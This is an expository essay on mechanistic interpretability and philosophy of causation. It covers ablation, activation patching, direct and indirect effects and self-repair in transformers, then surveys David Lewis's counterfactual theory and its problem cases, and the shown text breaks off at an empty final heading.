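# Causal importance and causal dependence in neural networks, and what self-repair shows about the difference

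## How the contribution of a network component is measured

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, part by part, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. They often want to know how much one part contributed to one output, and the obvious test is to remove the part and see what changes. But a part can produce an output that would have appeared without it, because other parts compensate for its removal. Researchers who found this pattern in language models named it self-repair. Philosophers have described the same pattern in cases where a cause has a backup.

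In this pattern, what a component adds to an output in the intact network differs from what the output loses when the component is removed. Defining either quantity exactly requires some terms from the design of language models and some from the statistics of causation.

### The transformer as a running sum

Work on self-repair mostly concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Researchers therefore usually subtract the average logit from each logit before measuring a component's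 effect, so that they don't mistake a shift common to all tokens for an effect on one of them.

For each position in the text the network keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts out as the embedding of the token at that position, a list that the network learned for that token, and layer after layer then adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and point out that it does no processing of its own. All the computation happens in the layers, each of which takes the current sum as its input and adds its output back in:

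$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $z^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of that layer's attention part, and $m^{l}$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) part.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head takes information from the vectors at earlier positions and adds it to the vector at the current one. The layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the usual presentation, which stacks the results of all heads and multiplies them by a single matrix. An MLP layer works on each position separately, and its output is also a sum, with one term per neuron. One can therefore split the residual stream into larger or smaller contributions. A component is any part that one can intervene on separately, whether a layer, a head or a neuron.

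At the position where the network has to predict the next token, then, the residual stream ends up as a plain sum of the embedding and everything the components have added. In a model with 32 layers that makes 65 vectors, and far more if one counts heads and neurons. Two further steps turn the sum into logits. Normalisation divides the vector by its own typical size,

$$\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}\,,$$

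where $d$ is the number of entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Unembedding then compares the result with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the inner product of the two is that token's logit. (This is the variant called RMSNorm. LayerNorm also subtracts the average entry and adds a learned constant, but those operations are linear and one can absorb them into the neighbouring weights. Only the division by $\sigma$ resists this treatment.)

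### A network as a causal model

Removing a component tests what would have happened had it behaved differently. Statisticians formalize such questions with structural causal models. In these models, exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, according to a probability distribution, and every other variable is a fixed function of its parents. An intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$, replaces the function for $Z$ with the constant $z'$ and leaves all other functions unchanged. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this removes the arrows into $Z$ and keeps the arrows out of it. Intervening on a variable therefore differs from observing it. For example, a falling barometer is associated with rain, but pushing its needle down by hand does not cause rain.

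McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a structural causal model in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of self-repair. The prompt is the exogenous variable, the component outputs and logits are the variables it determines, and the network's computational graph is the causal graph. They add that this describes the network's internals and does not imply that the network builds causal models of its training data or reasons about causes.

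Causal inference is easier in a neural network than in medicine in two ways. First, the researcher knows the network's causal graph down to the last parameter, whereas in medicine the graph is a hypothesis. Second, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, which the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this problem does not arise for a network, since researchers can run the same prompt under any intervention as often as they like. But the network's graph is enormous, its individual parameters have no obvious meaning, and it remains unclear how best to group them into units. McGrath and colleagues used whole layers, while conceding that layers are probably too coarse to capture everything of interest.

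### What to put in a component's place

To remove a head's output, one has to replace it with another value in the sum, and the choice of value matters more than one might think.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, so that the component adds nothing. It is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses zero ablation in its main experiments, acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Suppose a head adds roughly the same large vector whatever the text. Training will have fitted the later components to that vector, so removing it gives them input unlike any they received before. The prediction may get worse for this reason alone, even if the head carried no information about the prompt.

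Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over some collection of texts, $\tilde z = \mathbb{E}[Z(u)]$. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes only the information that varies across the chosen texts. What the texts have in common, such as generic processing of grammar, stays in place. That is often what one wants, but the average may be a value that the component never takes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relays an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, so mean ablation sets the neurons to a pair of activations that never occurs.

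Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on a different prompt, $\tilde z = Z(\tilde u)$, so every replacement is something the component really produces. The measurement is noisy because the other prompt may happen to favour the same answer or a close rival, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts. They also warn against confusing this method with mean ablation. Resample ablation averages the effects of inserting many different activations, whereas mean ablation measures the effect of inserting their average. The two procedures can give quite different results because the network has many nonlinear steps.

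More unusual options include adding random noise to the embeddings and searching for the constant that harms the model's performance least. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which compared techniques on models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that the choice of method and output measure can lead to different interpretations. The phrase "the effect of removing a component" is therefore a little imprecise, because researchers measure the effect of replacing its output with something specific on a particular prompt or set of prompts.

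Activation patching uses this dependence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". One runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the outputs of, say, the MLP layers. Then one runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one layer's output with the saved output from that layer, and checks how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. They usually lie between their values in the two unpatched runs. Repeating this for every layer locates the ones that process information about the landmark.

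The choice of the other prompt determines what the procedure measures. With an Italian version of the sentence, it would find the layers that represent the language. If the prompts differed only in saying "in the city of" or "in the country of", it would find the layers that determine which attribute of the Colosseum the model retrieves. The Colosseum and Louvre experiment would miss a component that represents only that the answer is a place, because its output is the same on both prompts.

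One can also patch in the opposite direction. Copying an activation from the altered prompt into the original run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour. Copying from the original prompt into the altered run, or denoising, tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If a component is active when either of two earlier components is, like an OR gate, noising one of the earlier components has no effect because the other still has its original value, but denoising one restores the output. If the component needs both inputs, like an AND gate, noising either input breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one does not restore it. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all forms of noising, since they put a foreign value into the original run, so they also fail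 to detect an OR gate's inputs when only one is ablated.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

After replacing a component's output, one still has to decide how the rest of the network is allowed to change in response. Let $Z$ be the component, $z$ its output in the intact run and $z'$ the replacement. Let $M$ be all the other variables between the prompt and the output, and let $m(z)$ be their values when $Z$ has the value $z$ and the network otherwise runs normally. Let $Y(z, m)$ be the logit of interest, which may be that of the correct next token or of the model's top-ranked token.

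The **total effect** is the change in the logit when one alters the component and lets everything after it respond:

$$TE = Y(z', m(z')) - Y(z, m(z))$$

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. If the total effect is zero, the logit would have been the same had the component output $z'$ instead of $z$, so the logit did not depend on the component in roughly the sense defined by the philosopher David Lewis.

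The **direct effect** is the change when one alters the component and holds all other components at their original values:

$$DE = Y(z', m(z)) - Y(z, m(z))$$

The brute-force way to measure a component's direct effect is to save the outputs of all other components during the intact run and restore them after the ablation. This creates a combination of outputs that no ordinary run would produce, because later components keep the outputs they computed from an input that the ablation has since changed.

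The **indirect effect** reverses the arrangement. The component keeps its original value, while everything after it takes the values it would have taken had the component changed:

$$IE = Y(z, m(z')) - Y(z, m(z))$$

These notions come from epidemiology, where James Robins and Sander Greenland gave them a formal shape in 1992, and from Pearl's later work. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, uses an old example about a birth-control pill. People suspect the pill of causing thrombosis. It also prevents pregnancies, and pregnancy is itself a cause of thrombosis, so by that route the pill reduces the risk. The total effect mixes the two and could come out small even if the pill were quite harmful in itself. It also varies with everything that bears on a woman's chances of becoming pregnant. The direct effect does not, and for that reason Pearl considers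 it the more useful quantity for scientific explanation. (For deciding whether to approve the pill, one might well want the total.)

In Pearl's account, measuring a direct effect requires choosing the values at which to hold the intermediate variables fixed. The formula above holds them at the values they would have had without the change, which gives what he calls the natural direct effect. Holding them at values one chooses gives a controlled direct effect, which can differ. Suppose a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug then has no natural direct effect on that patient, but it has a controlled direct effect at a suitable dose of aspirin. In a linear system, the choice of values doesn't change the direct effect. The last step from the residual stream to the logits is almost linear, so the choice matters little there. The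 derivation below uses this near-linearity.

The total effect does not in general equal the sum of $DE$ and $IE$ as defined above. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts how Robins and Greenland made the books balance. They defined a second kind of indirect effect, in which the cause already has its new value while the intermediate variables move:

$$TE - DE = Y(z', m(z')) - Y(z', m(z))$$

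When the output is a sum with separate terms for $Z$ and for $M$, the two kinds of indirect effect are equal, because a given change in $M$ changes the output by the same amount whatever the value of $Z$.

The same experiment can have a different name in the original papers, because the name depends on what one treats as the cause. When Vig and colleagues brought this kind of analysis to language models, they treated a change in the prompt as the cause and the component as the intermediate variable. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and compared the probability of "he" (3.1 per cent) with that of "she" (22.4 per cent), a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measure effects as proportional changes, so the total effect of the new word was $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. To find how much of such an effect passes through one neuron, they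 keep the original prompt but give the neuron the value it would have had with "man". The result is an indirect effect of the word, but it is also a total effect of changing the neuron if one treats the neuron as the cause. Mueller likewise uses "indirect effect" for the outcome of activation patching.

Path patching can measure effects that lie between the total effect and the direct effect. It lets a change in one component reach only one chosen target. When that target is the output, the result is the direct effect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate why this is useful with two possible arrangements. Component A may influence the output only through B, or it may influence the output directly while B reads A's output and boosts or cancels the signal. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these arrangements, but patching only the connection from A to the output can.

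### Why the unembedding gives the direct effect

Carrying out the patchwork run described above for thousands of components would be tedious, but it is unnecessary because the residual stream is a sum. McGrath and colleagues give the full derivation, which is short.

Write $c_i$ for the vector that component $i$ adds to the residual stream at the final position, counting the embedding as one more component. The final stream is $z^L = \sum_i c_i$. Let $v_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$, after one has multiplied in the learned constants from the normalisation step. Then the logit of $t$ is

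$$\ell_t = \frac{z^L \cdot v_t}{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i c_i \cdot v_t$$

where $\sigma$ is the normalisation factor from the intact run. An inner product with a sum is the sum of the inner products, so the logit breaks up into one number per component, $\ell_t^{(i)} = c_i \cdot v_t / \sigma$. Computing this number is what people mean by reading a component's output through the unembedding. It treats $c_i$ as if it were the entire residual stream, except that it keeps the factor $\sigma$ from the real one.

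Now replace the output of component A, $c_A$, with $\tilde c_A$, and hold every other $c_i$ and $\sigma$ at their original values. That is precisely the situation in the definition of the direct effect. Subtract the old logit from the new one and all the terms that did not change cancel:

$$DE = \frac{\tilde c_A \cdot v_t}{\sigma} - \frac{c_A \cdot v_t}{\sigma}$$

With zero ablation, $\tilde c_A$ is zero, so the first term disappears and the direct effect of the ablation is minus the value read off through the unembedding. With resample ablation, the first term is usually small, because a component's output on an unrelated prompt has no particular tendency to favour token $t$. One pass through the intact network therefore gives the direct effects of all components, exactly for zero ablation and approximately for resample ablation.

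The logit splits into independent pieces only if $\sigma$ is held fixed. This factor depends on the whole residual stream, so if it could vary, changing one term would rescale all the others. In a real ablation, $\sigma$ does change. It is therefore consistent to treat it as another member of $M$, which keeps its original value for the direct effect and responds to the ablation for the total effect.

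The same equation helps trace what happens after an ablation. Apart from changes in the normalisation factor, a logit can change only if some component's contribution to it changes. If later parts of the network make up for a missing head, the compensation must therefore appear in the contributions of particular components. One can find these components by applying the unembedding to every component's output, with and without the head in place, and comparing the results.

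### A worked example

In an invented example, only three components of a network contribute to the logit of some token. A contributes 2.0, B contributes 0.0 and C contributes 1.0. A comes before B, and for simplicity the normalisation factor never changes. If we zero-ablate A and let the rest of the network run, B's contribution rises from 0.0 to 1.4.

| | Intact network | After ablation of A |
|---|---|---|
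| A | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 2.4 |

If A is removed while B and C keep their original values, the logit is 0.0 + 0.0 + 1.0 = 1.0, so the direct effect is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0. If B and C can change, the logit is 2.4, so the total effect is 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6. The compensation is the difference, −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. Adding up the changes in the later components (1.4 for B, none for C) gives the same figure. So does the formula for the indirect effect, since keeping A at 2.0 and setting B to 1.4 raises the logit from 3.0 to 4.4.

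Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a loss of 0.6 cuts the token's odds to about 55 per cent of their original value, relative to a rival token whose logit is unchanged. A loss of 2.0 would have cut them to about 14 per cent. Someone who saw only the ablation would conclude that A matters moderately. If nothing makes up for the loss of C, ablating C lowers the logit by the full 1.0. C is then more important than A by total effect, although A's direct effect is twice as large. B scores zero on both measures, because it contributes nothing in the intact network and removing it changes nothing, yet it is the reason that removing A changes so little.

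Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, calculate self-repair the same way, as the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect of the ablated head. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3. They use "direct effect" for the contribution itself, so A's direct effect would be 2.0 in their usage and −2.0 in the definition above.

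### What one would expect an ablation to do

Without knowing about self-repair, one would expect the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct one. Taking away a component takes away what it adds to the logit. It also takes away part of the input of every later component that makes use of it, and a component with worse input should, if anything, do worse. Suppose C had needed the output of A to produce its 1.0, and B had stayed at zero. Ablating A would then have cost 2.0 directly and another 1.0 through C, for a total effect of −3.0. Rushing and Nanda call this kind of further loss downstream breakage. For the total effect to come out smaller than the direct one, later components would have to do more for the right answer with less to go on. It is not obvious why training would bring that about, given that in normal use a model never has to do without one of its heads.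 (Some developers do train with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and there one might expect some robustness.)

This expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the definitions. They allow an indirect effect to work against the direct one, as it does with the pill.

As expected, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers has large total effects and almost no direct effect. A made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda illustrates why. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer takes the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The neuron's input weights have to pick up what the head adds to the residual stream, but this output need not resemble the unembedding vector of "Prize". If it doesn't,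 the head has no direct effect. Ablating the head still makes the prediction fail, because the neuron no longer receives the embedding of "Nobel".

Much of what components add at earlier positions in the text has no direct effect on the logits for the next token. Those logits come from the residual stream at the last position, and anything added at another position can get there only through an attention head. Very late layers, in contrast, have hardly anything after them, so their total effect is almost entirely direct.

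An early layer can therefore have a direct effect of nearly zero and a large total effect, because it affects the output through other components. Components with a large direct effect and a small total effect, like A in the example, are more puzzling. McGrath and colleagues measured both effects throughout a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers.

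## Lewis on causation and counterfactual dependence

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to describe a cause whose effect would have happened without it. Much of the debate goes back to Lewis (1973), *Causation*.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave two definitions of a cause as if they were equivalent. In the first, a cause is an object followed by another, where objects like the first are always followed by objects like the second. In the second, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Philosophers up to the 1970s mostly built on the first definition. They took a cause to be a member of a minimal set of conditions that, given the laws of nature, suffice for the effect. Lewis objected that such a set can also include a mere backup or a side effect of the real cause. He developed Hume's second definition instead.

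Lewis limited his theory to particular events, such as this fire or that kiss, and excluded general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". The theory explains what makes something one of the causes of an event, but doesn't rank causes as major or minor. It also assumes deterministic laws, although his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) extend it to chance events, using the test of whether the effect would have been much less probable without the cause.

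### Causal dependence

Let $c$ and $e$ be two distinct possible events, and let $O(c)$ be the proposition that $c$ occurs. Then $e$ causally depends on $c$ if two counterfactuals are true:

$$O(c)\ \Box\!\!\rightarrow O(e) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg O(c)\ \Box\!\!\rightarrow \neg O(e)$$

The symbol $\Box\!\!\rightarrow$ means "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...", and $\neg$ means "not". So $e$ would occur if $c$ did, and would not occur if $c$ did not. When both events actually occurred, the first counterfactual is automatically true, so only the second needs checking.

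The events have to be distinct because some counterfactuals hold for reasons unrelated to causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example that you would not have said "Hello" loudly if you had not said it, although saying it did not cause you to say it loudly.

Lewis determines whether a counterfactual is true by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. The more a world resembles the actual world, the closer it is. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. It is also trivially true if A is impossible. Any two worlds can be compared for closeness, though they may tie. Because the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is, the first counterfactual is automatically true when both events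 have occurred.

This account explains some odd logical behaviour of counterfactuals. If a match would light if someone struck it, it doesn't follow that it would light if someone struck it in a room without oxygen. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, compare this with distances on a map. The closest town with a bank may have no hardware store, while the closest town with both a bank and a restaurant is a little further away and has one. For similar reasons, one can't always chain two true counterfactuals together to get a third.

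Whether a counterfactual is true then depends on which similarities between worlds count. Suppose it's true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. Critics objected that a world in which he presses it but a wire fails and prevents the war looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied that we should work out the standard of similarity from the counterfactuals that seem clearly true or false, rather than decide on it in advance. This is a fair reply, but it means the standard can't do much to settle a counterfactual that people disagree about.

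### Why backtracking is excluded

A drop in air pressure lowers the reading of a barometer and then brings a storm. Lewis holds that if the reading had not dropped, the pressure would still have dropped and the barometer would have been wrong. He therefore rejects the claim that if the reading had not dropped, the pressure would not have dropped either, at least on the reading of counterfactuals that matters for causation. Philosophers call this claim a backtracking counterfactual because it runs from an effect back to its cause. Accepting it would lead to the mistaken conclusion that the storm depends causally on the barometer, since there would have been no storm without the drop in pressure.

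Lewis could have blocked the inference from effect to cause by requiring causes to come before their effects. He declined because the barometer drops before the storm, so the rule would not stop the drop from counting as a cause of the storm. The rule would also exclude backward causation by definition and make any explanation of the direction of time by the direction of causation trivial.

Lewis's own argument relies on how similar other possible worlds are to ours. Under deterministic laws, a world that always obeys our laws but differs from ours today must also differ at every earlier time. A world that shares our past but differs today must therefore contain at least a small violation of our laws, which Lewis calls a miracle. The later the miracle happens, the longer the two worlds match exactly. So the closest world without some event normally matches ours until just before the event,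 diverges through a small local miracle, and obeys our laws from then on.

The philosopher Adam Elga found a problem with this. Lewis needed it to be much harder to join a different past to our actual future than to join a different future to our actual past. If someone had never cracked an egg this morning, it would seem to take many miracles to produce the egg in the pan, the shell in the bin and the memory of cracking it. Elga showed that a single small miracle is enough. If we take the world a few minutes after the egg went into the pan, shift a few molecules and run the laws backwards, the egg no longer leaps up into its shell. Instead, as we go back in time, it sits in the pan and slowly rots. This history is extremely improbable, but it breaks no law except at the moment when the molecules shift, and from then on everything matches our world.

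Collins and colleagues think that a theory of causation can do without Lewis's explanation. They suggest instead requiring causes to precede their effects. They would then take the state of the world at the time of $c$, change it locally just enough to remove $c$, let the actual laws run forward, and see whether $e$ happens. The local change works much like the intervention $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$ in a structural causal model.

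The same method works for small models in which each variable is 1 if an event occurs and 0 if it does not. To remove an event, one sets its variable to 0, leaves the earlier variables unchanged and recomputes the later ones.

### Chains, and a backup that never acts

Lewis defines causation in terms of chains of causal dependence. A causal chain is a sequence of actual events in which each event after the first depends causally on the one before it. One event is a cause of another if a causal chain leads from the first to the second. Dependence is sufficient for causation, since a chain may have only one step. But it is not necessary, because an event C can depend on an event B, and B on an event A, without C depending on A. Lewis's definition therefore makes causation transitive even though dependence is not.

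Lewis adds chains to handle preemption. Two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him. The second, who would have shot otherwise, holds his fire when he sees the first pull the trigger. Let $A$ stand for the first assassin's shot and $R$ for the second's readiness to shoot. The first bullet is in flight if the first assassin has shot ($D = A$). The second assassin shoots if he is ready and the first does not shoot ($F = R \land \neg A$). The dictator dies if the first bullet is in flight or the second assassin shoots ($E = D \lor F$).

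| | First shoots ($A$) | Second is ready ($R$) | First bullet in flight ($D$) | Second shoots ($F$) | Dictator dies ($E$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without the first shot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the second's readiness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without the first bullet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The death does not depend on the first assassin's shot, since the second would have stepped in. But the bullet in flight depends on the shot, and the death depends on the bullet, because the second assassin has already given up by the time the bullet is in the air. So a two-step chain of dependence connects the shot to the death. No chain starts from the second assassin's readiness, because removing it changes nothing else in the model. The first assassin is therefore a cause and the second is not, as nearly everyone would say.

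This solution needs the ban on backtracking. If the absence of the bullet meant that the first assassin had never fired, the second would have fired and the dictator would have died anyway, so the death would not depend on the bullet. The solution also needs an intermediate event that comes after the backup is out of action but before the two processes would have merged. The *Postscripts* call cases with such an event early preemption.

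### Late preemption

In a case from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had stood. Let $S$ be Suzy's throw and $B$ be Billy's. Suzy's rock hits if she throws ($H_S = S$), Billy's hits if he throws and hers has not already hit ($H_B = B \land \neg H_S$), and the bottle shatters if either rock hits it ($E = H_S \lor H_B$).

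| | Suzy throws ($S$) | Billy throws ($B$) | Suzy's rock hits ($H_S$) | Billy's rock hits ($H_B$) | Bottle shatters ($E$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without Suzy's throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without Billy's throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without Suzy's hit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model differs from that of the assassins only in what stops the backup. The first assassin's shot stops the backup there, and would still do so if the bullet were removed. Billy's rock misses only because Suzy's has already hit, so removing any event between her throw and the shattering would let Billy's rock break the bottle. The shattering therefore depends on none of these events, and no chain of dependence connects it to Suzy's throw. By the 1973 definition, she did not cause the bottle to break, which is plainly wrong.

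Lewis came to reject the reply that the shattering did depend on Suzy's throw because it was a fragile event. He calls an event fragile if it could not have occurred at a different time or in a different manner. Without Suzy, the bottle would have shattered a moment later and in a slightly different way, so if the shattering is that fragile, it would not have occurred without her throw. Lewis admits in the *Postscripts* that he ignored late preemption for years because he thought he had this reply ready.

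Lewis's counterexample is a man who eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. A full stomach slows the poison's passage into the blood, so the dinner slightly changes the time and manner of the man's death. If the death is extremely fragile, the dinner is one of its causes. A firing squad raises the same problem. If eight bullets cause a different death from seven, they also cause a different death from nine, so a soldier who refused to shoot would have caused the death just as much as those who fired. One would need a strict standard of fragility for Suzy and a lenient one for the dinner, and Lewis did not know how to justify the switch.

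### Two causes at the same moment

Suppose the two rocks hit the bottle together, each hard enough to break it. Then $E = S \lor B$, with both throws equal to 1. The bottle still shatters if one throw is removed, and survives only if both are. This is overdetermination in the narrow sense, where nothing favors one throw over the other as the cause. Among these variables, the shattering does not depend on either throw, and no chain of dependence leads to it from either. In 1973 Lewis set such cases aside in a footnote because he had no firm opinion about whether each is a cause or neither is.

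Lewis takes them more seriously in the *Postscripts*, because the philosopher Martin Bunzl observed that a close look at a standard example often reveals an intermediate event that both causes produce jointly. Suppose two neurons stimulate a third, which fires vigorously when it receives both signals and feebly when it receives one. Either kind of firing is enough to set off a fourth neuron. The vigorous firing depends on each of the first two neurons, and the fourth neuron's firing depends on the vigorous firing. A chain of dependence therefore runs from each of the first two neurons to the fourth, so each of the two is a cause.

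The second link holds only if the third neuron would not have fired at all without its vigorous firing. If a feeble firing would have taken its place, the fourth neuron would have fired regardless. Lewis says openly that he is assuming complete removal, and thinks that one should generally imagine an event as cleanly gone, without a near copy in its place. (Researchers who ablate a component face a similar choice about what to put in its place.)

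For cases without any such intermediate event, Lewis was content to accept whatever the best theory of the clearer cases implied. Even if neither throw counts as a cause, the larger event made up of both throws does, because the bottle would not have broken if neither throw had happened.

### The hiker and the boulder

Counting chains of dependence as causation makes the first assassin a cause, but it also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. In another example from Hall, a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and walks on unharmed. Let $R$ stand for the boulder's fall. The hiker ducks if the boulder falls ($D = R$), it hits him if it falls and he does not duck ($H = R \land \neg D$), and he walks on if it does not hit him ($W = \neg H$).

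| | Boulder falls ($R$) | Hiker ducks ($D$) | Boulder hits him ($H$) | Hiker walks on ($W$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without the boulder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Without the duck | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The hiker's ducking depends on the boulder, and his walking on depends on his ducking. But his walking on does not depend on the boulder, since he would have kept walking without it. By the chain definition, the boulder still caused him to walk on. To most people, the boulder seems to have nearly stopped him, not helped him keep going.

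In *Causation as Influence* (2000), Lewis accepted the conclusion, though with "some ambivalence". He considered cases where Black makes a move against Red, Red makes a countermove, and the countermove wins, and he argued that Black's move is a cause of Red's victory. People resist this partly because moves like Black's generally help Black, but that doesn't settle what caused what in this case. Red would also have won without Black's move, but anyone who accepts that the first assassin caused the death has already agreed that a cause need not make that kind of difference. Lewis added that historians routinely trace an event back through a series of steps and call the first step a cause of the last, without asking whether the last would have happened anyway.

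Lewis's best argument for transitivity is the one about the assassin, but it is strong only if chains of dependence are the right way to handle preemption. If another account handled that case correctly, we could drop transitivity and stop calling the boulder a cause.

Some other apparent failures of transitivity are easier to explain. In an example by Douglas Ehring, someone throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts did not cause the ignition. L. A. Paul answers that the salts caused the flame to be purple, but the flame's touching the material caused the ignition. The effect in the first link is not the cause in the second, so the links do not form a chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this answer does not work for the boulder example.

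### Quasi-dependence

The chain definition still gave the wrong result for Suzy, so the *Postscripts* add another way to be a cause. If Billy were absent and Suzy's rock followed exactly the same path, the shattering would depend on her throw. The process from throw to shattering would be the same as in the actual case, and so would the laws. If whether a process is causal depends only on the process and the laws, then the actual process is causal too, even though the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw when Billy is present. Lewis says that the shattering quasi-depends on her throw. In general, an effect quasi-depends on an event if the process between them is just like processes that show dependence in most other surroundings. Each step in a causal chain can now be either dependence or quasi-dependence.

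The shattering does not quasi-depend on Billy's throw, because his rock never hits the bottle and there is no completed process to compare. When both rocks hit the bottle at the same time, the shattering quasi-depends on both throws, so both are causes.

*Causation as Influence* withdrew the proposal because of trumping, a type of case that Jonathan Schaffer had discovered. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They obey the higher-ranking officer, so they advance because of the major. But the process that began with the sergeant's shout may have run uninterrupted, exactly as it would have if the major had been silent and the soldiers had advanced because of the sergeant. The advance would then quasi-depend on the sergeant's order, even though that order did not cause it. The major's shout might in fact block the sergeant's signal somewhere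 in a soldier's brain. Lewis thought that nobody knew whether it does, and that the mere possibility of a case without such a block was enough to refute the definition.

### Influence

So far the only question has been whether the effect would have occurred. Lewis's final theory also considers when and how. He calls a very specific version of an event, or a very specific event much like it, an alteration of that event. A shattering one millisecond later, or into more pieces, would be an alteration of the actual one. He deliberately left open whether an alteration is the same event or a different one, and so avoided the question of how fragile events are. Then $C$ influences $E$ if there is a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations $C_1, C_2, \dots$ of $C$, and a range $E_1, E_2, \dots$ of alterations of $E$, at least some of which differ, such that

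$$C_1\ \Box\!\!\rightarrow E_1, \quad C_2\ \Box\!\!\rightarrow E_2, \quad \dots$$

where each letter now stands for the proposition that the alteration occurs. The idea resembles one from the 1973 paper, where Lewis described how the possible readings of a barometer depend on the possible pressures of the air. Yes/no variables are too coarse to show influence, since they record only whether the bottle broke.

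If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, thrown a little sooner, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently, but the same changes to Billy's throw would have made practically no difference. Likewise, the soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", whatever the sergeant shouted, but they would still have advanced if only the sergeant had shouted it.

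Lewis kept the chains, with each step now a relation of influence, because a good enough backup can remove influence too. In a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he will do so of his own accord, and leaves him alone. If she had seen anything else, she would have taken control and produced the same behaviour. Jones's initial brain state therefore does not influence his behaviour, since any change to it would lead to the same result. But it does influence his brain state a moment later, after the neuroscientist has decided not to intervene, and that later state influences what he does. Keeping the chains also means that the boulder still counts as a cause of the hiker's walking on.

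The main objection is that far too many things have influence. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December keeps a forest from burning in January, and the forest burns in February instead. The rain affected when the fire happened, and probably its extent, but Bennett thought common sense would call it a cause of the delay and not of the fire. The dinner before the poison again counts as a cause of the death. Even a distant planet pulls slightly on Suzy's rock. Lewis answered that influence comes in degrees and that negligible amounts can be ignored, just as we call a box empty when it contains some dust. This deals with the planet, but not with rain that delays a fire by a month. For such cases, he accepted that events which delay an effect are among its causes.

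Billy's throw is also a problem for the definition. If he had thrown early enough, his rock would have arrived first and the shattering would have been different. To deny that his throw influenced the shattering, we must count that alteration as too distant, but an equally large change to Suzy's throw may be needed to show her influence. The definition contains no measure of distance that would settle such cases.

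### Is causation simply dependence?

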